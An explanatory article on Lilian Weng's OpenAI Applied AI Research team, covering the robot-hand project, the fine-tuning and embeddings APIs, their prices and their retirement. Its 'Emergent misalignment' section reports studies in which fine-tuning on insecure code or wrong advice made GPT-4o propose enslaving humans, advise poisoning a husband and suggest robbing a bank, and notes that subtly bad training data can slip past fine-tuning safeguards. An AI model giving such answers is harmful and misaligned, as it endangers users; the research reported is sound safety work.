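# Lilian Weng's Applied AI Research team at OpenAI: the fine-tuning and embeddings APIs and the move to safety work

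## From robotics to applied research, 2018 to early 2021

Lilian Weng is an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2024 and returned in July 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported. From the beginning of 2021, she led its Applied AI Research team, which worked on using large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text a user supplies) in products. The team launched early versions of OpenAI's fine-tuning, embeddings and moderation services for outside developers.

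The Org's company directory entry, *Lilian Weng*, lists a doctorate in complex systems and networks from Indiana University Bloomington, then jobs at Dropbox and the lending company Affirm. Weng joined OpenAI in February 2018 and first worked on a robot hand.

### The robot hand and the end of robotics

The robotics team wanted a single human-like hand to solve a Rubik's cube. Existing software could easily work out the moves, so Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used machine learning to sense where the cube was and to turn its faces without dropping it. They trained two neural networks in a physics simulator. One estimated the cube's position from three camera images. The other controlled the fingers and learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for success. No simulator matches a real hand exactly,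 so a network that has mastered one simulation can fail badly on the physical robot. The team therefore kept changing the simulation. Training began in one fixed environment, and each time the network reached a set level of performance, the software widened the range over which it varied the size and mass of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other properties. After practising under so many conditions, the network could adjust to the real hand as one more variation. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 face rotations to undo, and 20% of the time on the hardest, which take 26.

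The team used the simulator mostly to get around a shortage of data. In a talk transcribed by Girl Geek X (2019), Weng explained that reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts, but robots are fragile and expensive, and a small change in a robot's condition can make the data already collected from it useless. The simulator produced about two years of experience per hour, which Weng compared to the output of 17,000 physical robots. Varying the simulation made training take longer. On an earlier task, turning a block in the palm, a network needed about three years of simulated experience to reach 40 successes when the environment stayed fixed, and about 100 years when everything varied. However, the network trained in the fixed environment had a median score of zero on the real hand.

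OpenAI gave up robotics in October 2020, a year after the cube result, but the news came out only the following July, after Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of the company and coauthor of the robot paper, mentioned it on a podcast. VentureBeat reported it first, and *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021) followed on July 20. Zaremba said that OpenAI made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, and that the lack of it "was holding us back in terms of robotics". He had also come to prefer pretraining, in which a model learns general features from a large body of data before turning to a particular task. He said pretraining yields "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'" than the robotics approach, though the number is figurative. He added that a company whose mission was robotics would probably have carried on.

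An OpenAI spokesperson gave VentureBeat a different explanation. The company had decided "last October" to stop the robotics work and move the team to other projects, because other approaches led to faster progress in its reinforcement learning research. The spokesperson cited reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and training rewards the kind they prefer, but did not mention data. The two accounts are compatible, since work on language could draw on existing text, while the robotics team had to generate its own data. VentureBeat suggested money as a third reason, because robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun to sell access to its models. The timing makes this plausible, but neither Zaremba nor the spokesperson gave that reason, and there is no direct evidence for it.

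### GPT-3, the API and the limits of a prompt

OpenAI had begun to sell access to GPT-3, the language model it introduced in May 2020. Soon after that introduction, it launched an application programming interface (API) that lets outside developers' programs send requests to the company's models. In an end-of-year update, OpenAI (2020) called the API its first commercial product. Developers pay by use, sending a prompt in ordinary language and getting text back, but they don't receive the model itself. By the time the robotics news broke, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI figures repeated by VentureBeat.

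A model of this kind predicts what comes next. Christine Payne, a colleague of Weng's who spoke at the same Girl Geek X event, gave an example. After the words "Hello, my", a well-trained model should give "name" a probability of around 90%, and then give "is" a probability close to 100%. No single word should be as likely after that, because many names would fit. To generate text, a program draws from these probabilities, adds the result to the text and repeats. Each draw produces a token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word and is also the unit of billing. A common word like "name" is usually one token, while a rarer one like "unscrambling" may break into several.

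A developer could get quite far with prompts alone. For example, a shop that wanted to sort incoming messages into billing, delivery and complaints could describe the task in a sentence and paste in a message. If that worked poorly, it could try few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the model's input. The shop would enter three old messages, each followed by the right label, and then the new message without a label. The model would continue the pattern by supplying the missing label. Prompting didn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and it required neither a machine learning team nor a large dataset.

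But every request had to include the examples. Ten examples of 100 tokens each added 1,000 billed tokens per request, or ten million over 10,000 messages. GPT-3 could also handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, including both the prompt and the answer, so a shop with 5,000 correctly sorted messages on file could show the model only a handful of them.

Fine-tuning removes that limit. It trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights. The shop would train the model on all 5,000 sorted messages and could then give it a new message with no examples attached. Fine-tuning isn't a good way to teach a model facts, though. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, later advised using it for specialized tasks and styles. He recommended putting facts in the prompt, which he compared to "taking an exam with open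 notes".

Other jobs don't require generated text. To find which of its 50,000 help pages best matches a question, the shop needs a way to compare texts, and it can't fit them all into a prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a piece of code, so that related items have similar lists. "Where is my parcel?" and "The order never arrived" have no words in common, but their lists should be close together, and the list for "Please close my account" should be further away. Payne had seen the same effect in a model that composed music, which had learned similar lists for different French composers.

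Developers reach each of these functions through an endpoint, its own address within the API. The shop's program can send a customer's question to the embeddings endpoint and get numbers back, or send it to the moderation endpoint and get estimates of how likely the text is to be hateful, violent or otherwise unwanted.

### The team and its dates

The best source for when the team began is OpenAI's December 2022 interview with Weng, *The power of continuous learning* (2022). In it she says that she spent her first two and a half years on robotics and had led the Applied AI Research team "since the beginning of 2021". OpenAI's update of December 29, 2020 announced a reorganization. Dario Amodei, the vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project, and Mira Murati was put in charge of research, product and partnerships. OpenAI said the changes were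 meant to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Murati described the approach as careful use of the models in real products, partly to gain "experience with safe deployment". Weng's team went on to do this kind of work, but the update does not mention the team and is not evidence that the reorganization created it.

Weng gave her own account of the team in a farewell post when she left in November 2024. *Lilian Weng's Main Security Researcher Resigns From OpenAI*, a report from the Indonesian news site VOI, quotes the post in English that has plainly been translated, with the fine-tuning API appearing as "API refinement". Weng writes that she "built the first Applied Research team" and credits the team with launching the initial versions of the fine-tuning, embedding and moderation services. She also credits it with solutions for many early customers of the API, work that left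 much less of a public record.

The host of an OpenAI event had used similar words four months earlier, introducing her as someone who had "built and led applied research" (OpenAI, 2024). This gives her account some support, although hosts often base such introductions on what the speaker has supplied. When asked in the 2022 interview which projects she was proudest of, Weng named the robot hand and then several pieces of safety work, but not fine-tuning or embeddings. The evidence linking her team to those two services therefore comes mainly from the farewell post.

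Accounts differ on whether Weng joined OpenAI in 2017 or 2018, but the evidence favors 2018. The Org lists her there from February 2018 to November 2024, which is six years and nine months, and she wrote of "almost 7 years" in her farewell post. Two and a half years from February 2018 also runs to August 2020, shortly before the company dropped robotics. A 2017 start fits only if she arrived in the last weeks of that year. The earlier date may come from the cube project, which OpenAI began in May 2017, before she joined.

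### Who gets credit for what

Weng's publications followed the company's change of direction with a slight delay. In the CSAuthors publication list *Lilian Weng*, her last robotics paper is dated 2021, after the robotics work had ended. The two papers most closely tied to her new team, *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training* and *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, followed in 2022. The second describes the moderation system.

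Weng's place in the author lists differs a good deal between the papers. The robot-hand paper by Akkaya and colleagues lists its 18 authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what. On the embeddings paper, Arvind Neelakantan and Tao Xu are equal first authors, and Weng is last of 25. In machine learning the last author is often the person who supervised the work, which would suit a team lead, but the custom is too loose to justify calling the method hers. The moderation paper names her as one of three equal contributors. There is no comparable paper for fine-tuning. Rachel Lim spoke publicly for that service, and Weng's claim to a part in it rests on the sentence in her farewell post.

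Some of the robotics group moved to language along with her. Nikolas Tezak, Jerry Tworek, Peter Welinder and Qiming Yuan all worked on the robot hand and also co-wrote the embeddings paper. It is not known whether any of them reported to Weng. OpenAI has not published the size or membership of the Applied AI Research team, and author lists don't reliably show who belonged to it, since papers at the company routinely draw on several groups. The team's boundary is also unclear, because in the 2022 interview Weng mentions both the "Applied AI Research team" and "the Applied AI team", and the second name may refer to a larger part of the company.

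## The fine-tuning API, from its 2021 beta to its planned end in 2027

OpenAI opened fine-tuning to all its API customers as a beta around mid-2021. *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a notice on the company's developer forum, offered three of the four GPT-3 base models for training: ada, babbage and curie, from smallest to largest. Customers who wanted davinci, the largest of the four, had to fill in a form. Training was free at first, and customers paid only to use the finished model.

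### From a file to a private model

The shop with 5,000 sorted messages would start by writing a file that pairs each customer's message (the prompt) with the right label (the completion). One command in OpenAI's command-line tool then uploads the file and starts training the chosen base model. During training, the model estimates how likely each token of the right label is, and the software adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. The shop gets a private model with its own name, which the shop's program includes in each request.

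AIwire's *GPT-3 Made Better* describes Rachel Lim as lead engineer on the project and a member of OpenAI's "applied team". Lim said the main benefit was reliability. For some developers, the difference between 85% and 95% accuracy determined whether anyone would pay for their product.

In the beta, every fine-tuning run had to start from a base model. If the shop collected another 500 messages, it couldn't train its existing model further on them and had to train a new one on the whole file.

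### The launch evidence

OpenAI formally launched the fine-tuning API on December 14, 2021. *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports that one customer raised its correct outputs from 83% to 95% and that another halved its error rate by adding new data every week. It later mentions a customer whose unreliable outputs fell from 17% to 5%. This is probably the first result again, since 83% and 95% correct leave 17% and 5% wrong. The customer that halved its errors is probably Keeper Tax, which finds tax write-offs for freelancers. It added around 500 examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85% to 93%, so its errors fell from 15% to 7%.

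Another customer, Viable, which summarizes customer feedback, reported that its accuracy rose from 66% to 90%. Elicit, a research assistant, found that its fine-tuned model's results were 17% more accurate than those it got by prompting. Sana Labs, a learning company, reported a "60% improvement", but the post doesn't explain what that figure measures.

All of this is weak evidence for what a new customer should expect. OpenAI picked the customers, and the post includes none who tried fine-tuning and gave up. It also doesn't describe the customers' test sets or how hard they had worked on the prompts that fine-tuning replaced. If those prompts were careless, almost any alternative would have looked good.

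OpenAI's own test on grade-school math problems is better because it used a fixed dataset. According to VentureBeat, the company trained two sizes of GPT-3 on 8,000 examples. In the launch post, OpenAI reported two to four times the accuracy that prompting could achieve. But it called the dataset one of its most challenging, so accuracy with prompting was presumably low, and two to four times that could still be too low for a product.

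According to the post, fewer than 100 examples were enough to see a benefit, and each doubling of the examples added roughly the same gain. By that rule, going from 100 examples to 200 helps about as much as going from 2,500 to 5,000. The shop should therefore try a small file first, since the last few thousand messages would add relatively little.

### Whether it was cheaper

The post also promised that customization would make GPT-3 cheaper to run. Lim told VentureBeat that OpenAI charged a premium for fine-tuned models, but that most of them needed shorter prompts, which could save money overall. Any saving depends on the size of the premium. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models and services, gives the final prices, shown here per million tokens.

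| Model | Base version | Fine-tuned version | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $0.40 | $1.60 | 4 times |
| babbage | $0.50 | $2.40 | 4.8 times |
| curie | $2.00 | $12.00 | 6 times |
| davinci | $20.00 | $120.00 | 6 times |

(The list prints the fine-tuned davinci price as $120 per thousand tokens. This is apparently a misprint, as every other price is per million.)

At these prices, fine-tuning davinci saved money only if it cut the tokens per call to less than a sixth. Suppose fine-tuning lets the shop shorten a few-shot prompt from 1,250 tokens to 200. The long prompt costs 1,250 × $20 / 1,000,000, or 2.5 cents. The short one costs 200 × $120 / 1,000,000, or 2.4 cents, on the fine-tuned model. Removing 84% of the prompt therefore saves a tenth of a cent per message, or $10 on 10,000 messages.

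Even that saving disappears once the answer is included, because OpenAI charged the same rate for answer tokens as for prompt tokens. With a ten-token answer, the fine-tuned model and the base model both cost 2.52 cents per call. With a 100-token answer, the fine-tuned model costs 3.6 cents and the base model 2.7. By then OpenAI also charged for training, at $30 per million tokens for davinci, so a single pass over 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each would add $30.

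Fine-tuning could save customers much more if it let them switch to a smaller model. A 200-token call to a fine-tuned curie cost 0.24 cents, about a tenth of the price of the long davinci prompt. One developer who replied to the beta notice hoped to do this. The claim of lower costs was therefore true for some customers, but shorter prompts alone rarely saved money at the final prices. The premium may have been smaller in December 2021, so Lim may have been right when she spoke.

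### Fine-tuning as a safety tool

A separate OpenAI project had already used fine-tuning to make GPT-3 better behaved. It began with an API customer who wanted the model to be respectful, according to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) chose eight sensitive topics, including violence, health and injustice, and wrote down how the model should respond to each. They assembled 80 questions with answers of 40 to 340 words, written largely by a hired professional. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and ten covered topics the model had handled badly. The dataset was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's original training data.

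Training on any good prose might have improved the models, so Solaiman and Dennison also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. They tested all the models on 40 new questions and took three answers to each. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written an answer, scored how well it matched the intended position from 1 to 5. The models trained on the 80 examples scored higher than both the originals and the controls, and the improvement was greatest in the largest models. Their answers also received lower toxicity scores from automated software. On most tests of general ability, the largest of these models scored within one percentage point of the original.

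The training carried over to new subjects, as 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match among the 80 examples. However, it replaced some biases with others. When asked to describe women, the original models often produced words for motherhood or anatomy, while the retrained ones tended to produce "independent" but also "tomboy". The study covered only US English and mostly used a question-and-answer format. It is evidently also the basis for the launch post's remark about fewer than 100 examples. That makes the remark less useful to the shop, because learning a tone for sensitive topics is a different task from sorting messages.

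Solaiman and Dennison thank Weng, among many others, for feedback on drafts, and they point readers to the fine-tuning API for reproducing the results. They also note that the same method could in theory train a model to support nearly any position.

### Emergent misalignment

Later work showed that a small dataset can also make a model much worse, in ways not obviously connected to the data. In 2025 Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned (malicious or harmful) answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of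 questions the rate was 5.9%, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). The model proposed that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins with antifreeze.

Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. They also ran a control in which nearly identical insecure code appeared as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misalignment then went away. The apparent intention behind the code must therefore have mattered.

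Researchers at Imperial College London got malicious answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports tips. OpenAI researchers then generated wrong answers in eight fields, from law to car maintenance, and found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). For example, a model trained on bad car advice answered "Rob a bank" when asked for quick ways to make money (OpenAI, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization*, 2025).

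Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to what a model learns before fine-tuning, when it is trained on text containing many kinds of characters, including villains, and learns to imitate them. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad car advice, so training on such advice makes the model imitate villains in other ways too. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into distinct features. One feature, which responded strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made them behave better.

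Other groups have found similar evidence. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of these internal directions throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Villains may be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that some other features weaken during the harmful training, and that restoring them can make the model behave well again.

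In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that the model switches to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation. The closer a question was, the more evil the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same. When they told a model in its prompt to act evil, they found no such relationship.

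These results are evidence against a wholesale change of character, which should show up everywhere. They fit better with a weaker version of the explanation, in which training strengthens bad features mostly on questions that resemble the data. The cause remains contested, and the size of the effect varies enormously. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models whose weights anyone can download on 13 datasets. They scored each model from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. The most affected model scored 0.565, and the two newest scored 0.079 and 0.001. These low scores don't show that newer models are safe. The model that scored 0.079 still became far more deceptive, and the training method may have had little effect on the other because of its unusual architecture.

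### Screening customers' data

Anyone selling fine-tuning has to worry about unsafe examples in the training data, because customers supply it. During the beta, OpenAI asked developers to contact it before releasing a product, partly to discuss safety. When it opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, OpenAI said it checked training data with its moderation service and a second system based on GPT-4, to catch unsafe examples and preserve the model's safety features.

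Such checks should work well against openly hateful or violent examples. Wrong advice about brakes or a subtle flaw in a program is much harder to catch, and Wang and colleagues warn that such data may get past a fine-tuning API's safeguards. In their experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong. The villain feature had already become more active at 5%, before the usual test questions detected any misalignment, which suggests that a provider should examine the trained model as well as the data. In this case, training on another 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove nearly all of the misalignment.

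### Expansion and wind-down

The August 2023 release also replaced the original endpoint, which OpenAI scheduled to shut down on January 4, 2024. OpenAI retired the models trained through the old endpoint too, so customers who still needed them had to train again on newer base models. The new service handled examples of up to 4,000 tokens, twice the previous limit, and early testers shortened their prompts by as much as 90%.

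By April 2024, thousands of organizations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The job site Indeed had shortened its prompts by 80% and expanded from under one million messages a month to about 20 million. OpenAI predicted that "the vast majority of organizations" would eventually have customized models. It later added fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, but the choice of models stayed narrow. A developer noted in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a 2026 forum discussion, that ordinary fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and the reinforcement method only for o4-mini.

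OpenAI announced the end on May 7, 2026, and set out three dates in its deprecations list:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never used fine-tuning could not start.
- From July 2, 2026, organizations could no longer train new models unless they had used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- From January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to train new models either.

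Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. The company has scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and o4-mini to shut down on October 23, 2026.

OpenAI gave its reasons in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) on the blog of the software company Tessl. OpenAI wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that prompting has become cheaper and faster, so "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passage doesn't mention safety. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because better instruction-following removes much of the need to fine-tune for format and tone, two uses it had advertised in 2023. Some developers on the forum suspected that the company wanted to save money or computing power, but they offered no evidence.

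Other companies still sell fine-tuning. Sawers notes that Google offers it for Gemini and that Amazon's Bedrock offers it for Anthropic's Claude. Thinking Machines Lab, which Weng co-founded, launched a fine-tuning service called Tinker in 2025. Tinker trains open-weight models, so the base models its customers build on remain available after the developer stops serving them.

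## The 2022 embeddings paper and the endpoint built on it

OpenAI published the research behind its embeddings service on January 24, 2022, and opened the endpoint to customers the next day. Until then, researchers had usually built separate models for sentence similarity and search, and had tested them on different benchmarks. In *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used one family of text models, cpt-text, for both tasks and for classification, and a second family, cpt-code, for code search. Weng had written a blog post about contrastive learning, their training method, in May 2021. She evidently knew the subject well, but the post doesn't show that she designed the training procedure for these models.

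### How the training works

Contrastive training teaches a model to score true pairs of items above mismatched pairs. It needs many true pairs, and labeling them by hand would be slow and expensive, so Neelakantan and colleagues used pairs that already existed. For text, they took neighboring passages from the internet, which are usually about the same thing. For code, they paired each function with the description its programmer had written at the top.

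This signal was too weak to train a model from scratch, so the text models started from GPT models and the code models from Codex, OpenAI's model for writing programs. The text models came in four sizes, from 300 million to 175 billion parameters.

A GPT model produces a list of numbers for every token, but an embedding has to be a single list for the whole text. The researchers added a marker at the end of each text and used the last layer's numbers at that marker as the embedding. GPT models process text from left to right, so the numbers at the final position can reflect everything before it. The list has 1,024 numbers in the smallest model and 12,288 in the largest. To compare two lists, the software computes their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

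Suppose the shop from the earlier examples trains on a batch of three pairs, each a customer's question and the help page that answers it. The software compares every question with every page, which gives a grid of nine similarities. The three on the diagonal are for true pairs, and the other six serve as mismatches, so nobody has to write wrong answers. The software multiplies all nine by a scale, which training also adjusts, and turns each question's row into probabilities. The loss for a question is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its true page. The software then does the same for each page's column, using the probability given to the page's true question, and averages the two results.

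If true pairs score 0.8, all mismatches score 0.3 and the scale is 10, the scaled scores are 8 and 3. Each true partner then gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any one mismatch. For a batch of M pairs, the loss is

ln(1 + (M − 1) / 148)

With three pairs, the loss is about 0.013 and the true partner gets a probability of 98.7%. With 12,288 pairs, the batch size used for the smallest model, the loss is 4.43 and the probability is 1.2%. The embeddings are equally good in both cases, but the small batch leaves almost nothing to correct, while the large batch still trains the model to separate true pairs from mismatches.

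Neelakantan and colleagues point to hard negatives, which are mismatches that look plausible, as the reason large batches help. A batch of three might contain only one page about parcels, but a batch of thousands is likely to contain pages on late, lost and returned parcels, which the model has to learn to tell apart. The higher loss with larger batches doesn't by itself show that they train better models, because more wrong answers would raise the loss even if the model learned nothing from them.

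Their experiment supports this. They trained the 300-million-parameter model with two batch sizes and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The score, which depends on how high the first correct passage ranks, rose from 71.4 with batches of 1,536 to 84.7 with batches of 12,288. The larger models had to be trained with smaller batches, down to 4,976 for the largest, so they may have scored lower than they could have.

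### Results

The table compares OpenAI's best models trained without human-labeled pairs to the best earlier method the paper lists for the same kind of test. The measures differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Test | OpenAI | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, 7 tasks | 91.8 | 88.3 (DeCLUTR) |
| MS MARCO search | 22.7 | 18.4 (BM25) |
| Natural Questions search | 78.8 | 67.2 (Contriever) |
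| TriviaQA search | 82.1 | 76.4 (BM25) |
| Code search | 93.5 | 77.4 (GraphCodeBERT) |
| Sentence similarity | 71.1 | 79.8 (SimCSE) |
| BEIR search, 11 tasks | 44.2 | 47.6 (BM25) |

In the classification tests, the researchers kept the embeddings fixed and trained only a simple classifier on them. The largest model beat the best earlier model trained on labeled sentence pairs, which scored 90.2. Embeddings can also classify text without a trained classifier. In one test, the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter model with some extra training on labeled pairs, and gave each movie review the label, "positive" or "negative", whose embedding was closer to the review's. This was right 88.1% of the time, and 89.1% when they replaced the single words with short descriptive sentences. The shop could sort its messages into billing, delivery and complaints in the same way.

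BM25, a long-established formula for keyword search, ranks documents by how often they contain the words of the query and gives rare words more weight. OpenAI's largest model beat it on MS MARCO, where the task is to search about four million passages. Systems trained on labeled search data scored 44.3, almost twice as much as OpenAI's model. Training on neighboring passages was therefore a useful starting point for a search engine, but it did not replace training on real examples of questions and answers.

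Two percentages in the abstract by Neelakantan and colleagues don't match the paper's own results. The abstract gives a 14.7% gain over the best earlier unsupervised method on Natural Questions, but the score rose from 67.2 to 78.8, a gain of 17.3%. Dividing by 68.7, the score of OpenAI's own 1.2-billion-parameter model, gives 14.7%, so someone probably read the wrong row. On TriviaQA the abstract gives a gain of 10.6%, which is the gain over Contriever's score of 74.2. BM25 scored higher than Contriever, and the gain over BM25 is only 7.5%. Neither error changes which method scored highest. The abstract on OpenAI's website still has both figures.

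The code models had to find the right function among 1,000 candidates in six programming languages. They beat GraphCodeBERT by almost 25 points in PHP (97.2 against 72.5) but by only 12 in Python (99.9 against 87.9). The 300-million-parameter version averaged 93.4, almost as high as the 1.2-billion-parameter version's 93.5.

### Where the models fell short

The 175-billion-parameter model scored 8.7 points lower on sentence similarity than SimCSE, a far smaller open model. Longer training lowered similarity scores further but improved search and classification. Neelakantan and colleagues suggest that the tasks define similarity in conflicting ways. For example, a sentence and its negation are both relevant to the same search, but a similarity benchmark counts them as different. They also question whether similarity is well defined, asking whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates"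 are similar.

They didn't test this explanation directly, but another of their results fits it. When they trained the models further on labeled data in which contradictions count as mismatches, the gap to SimCSE shrank to 3.3 points. They had also prioritized search and classification when choosing which version of each model to evaluate, so they knowingly accepted part of the weakness in exchange for better results on those tasks.

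BEIR is a collection of search tasks in different fields, and a model gets no training on most of them. The 6-billion-parameter model, the largest with an unsupervised score, scored lower overall than BM25, a keyword formula. It did much better than BM25 on financial questions (39.7 against 23.6) but much worse on COVID-19 research (42.7 against 65.6), where scores fell as the models grew. BM25's lead on COVID-19 research may be partly because keyword search has an advantage when a query depends on an exact technical term.

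Training on MS MARCO's labeled data raised the largest model's BEIR score to 52.8, well above BM25's. The best rival systems scored up to 52.7 but needed more computation for each search.

### The endpoint, its prices and its risks

The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing text and code embeddings* (2022), offered three families of models:

- Text similarity models, for grouping and classifying texts
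- Text search models, with one version for queries and another for documents
- Code search models, with one version for descriptions and another for code

The shop would send its 50,000 help pages to the document model once and store the results. When a customer asked a question, the shop would send only the question to the query model and look for the closest stored pages.

OpenAI wrote that its search models outperformed previous methods on BEIR, which was true of the models in the API but not of the unsupervised models in the paper. The BEIR scores that OpenAI later published for the four API search models almost exactly match those of the versions trained on MS MARCO, so customers evidently got models trained on labeled data.

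The prices in OpenAI's deprecations list run from $4 per million tokens for ada, the smallest model, to $200 for davinci, the largest. These are the final prices, and the original ones may have been higher. If each help page has 500 tokens, the shop has 25 million tokens to embed, which would cost $100 with ada and $5,000 with davinci.

Some early customers got good results, though OpenAI chose which customers to feature, as it had with fine-tuning. FineTune Learning, an education company, used the curie search model to match textbook passages to learning objectives. The model ranked the right passage in its top five 89.1% of the time, compared with 64.5% for Sentence-BERT, an older open-source model. Human experts still did better, but they took hours to label a textbook that the software could label in seconds.

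Weng co-wrote the launch post with three others, which is some evidence beyond her farewell post of her team's link to embeddings. Neelakantan, however, describes himself on his website as the research lead for all three generations of the service.

Neelakantan and colleagues also warned customers that they expected embeddings to carry biases into the products that use them. Earlier research had found that text models pick up biases from their training data, including biases against women and Black people. An employer who ranked job applications by their similarity to "brilliant engineer", for instance, could favor men without mentioning gender. The researchers wanted restrictions and monitoring until better tests for bias existed, especially where embeddings could affect who gets resources or opportunities.

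### Reimers's critique and E5

Within days of the launch, Nils Reimers, a co-creator of Sentence-BERT, questioned in a blog post whether the new embeddings were state of the art. Yannic Kilcher covered the dispute in a February 2022 YouTube video, whose description appears in Let's Play Index's *OpenAI Embeddings (and Controversy?!)*. According to Kilcher's summary, Reimers found that much smaller open-source models often did better and would cost a fraction as much to use.

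Neelakantan sent Kilcher three comments, none of which dealt with cost. He said anyone could reproduce the paper's results on the financial questions with public code, and that he knew of no discrepancy. He also said the paper left out six BEIR datasets, as earlier work commonly had, because they weren't readily available. He joked that he was working on time travel so he could cite future papers, presumably because some of the rival models were newer than his.

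OpenAI's own figures support Reimers on cost. Davinci was 50 times as expensive as ada but scored only 3.8 points higher on BEIR (52.8 against 49.0), a gain few customers would have found worth the price. The evidence on quality is more mixed, since the OpenAI models did lead on classification and some kinds of search.

In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* (December 2022), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft introduced E5, a small model and the first to beat BM25 on BEIR without labeled data. They used much the same contrastive method as OpenAI but chose their training pairs more carefully. They collected 1.3 billion pairs, such as questions with popular answers and titles with articles, and trained a first model on all of them. They then used that model to rank each pair's passage against a million random ones and kept the pair only if its passage came first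 or second, which left about 270 million pairs.

Across 15 BEIR datasets, BM25 averaged 41.7 and the two larger E5 models averaged 42.9 and 44.2. On the 11 datasets in OpenAI's paper, the largest E5 model, with only about 335 million parameters, averaged 48.6, compared with 47.6 for BM25 and 44.2 for OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter model. Better training pairs probably explain much of E5's advantage, but its training batches of 32,768 may also have contributed.

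E5 also weakens part of Neelakantan's reply. All 15 datasets were publicly downloadable, and two of them, CQADupStack and SciDocs, were among the six that OpenAI had left out.

### Later models, 2022 to 2026

On December 15, 2022, OpenAI replaced its whole range of embedding models with a single one, text-embedding-ada-002. According to OpenAI's *New and improved embedding model* (2022), which Weng also co-wrote, it scored 53.3 on BEIR, slightly more than the old davinci model, and cost 99.8% less, so a $5,000 bill would have fallen to about $10. The new embeddings had 1,536 numbers instead of 12,288, which made them cheaper to store and search, and the model accepted texts four times as long. It was no better than davinci at classification, and OpenAI advised customers to try both for this.

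OpenAI announced in July 2023 that it would retire its first-generation embedding models, and it shut them down on January 4, 2024. Customers who still used them had to embed all their documents again, because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

Three weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI released a small and a large third-generation model. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) gives their scores on the MTEB benchmark. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, including Reimers, introduced the benchmark in *MTEB* (2022) because it was unclear whether a model that did well on similarity would do well on other tasks. On the English tasks, text-embedding-3-large scored 64.6, up from 61.0 for ada-002. It improved much more on multilingual search, from 31.4 to 54.9 on a separate benchmark. Customers could also cut its embeddings from 3,072 numbers to as few as 256 and still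 get better MTEB results than with ada-002.

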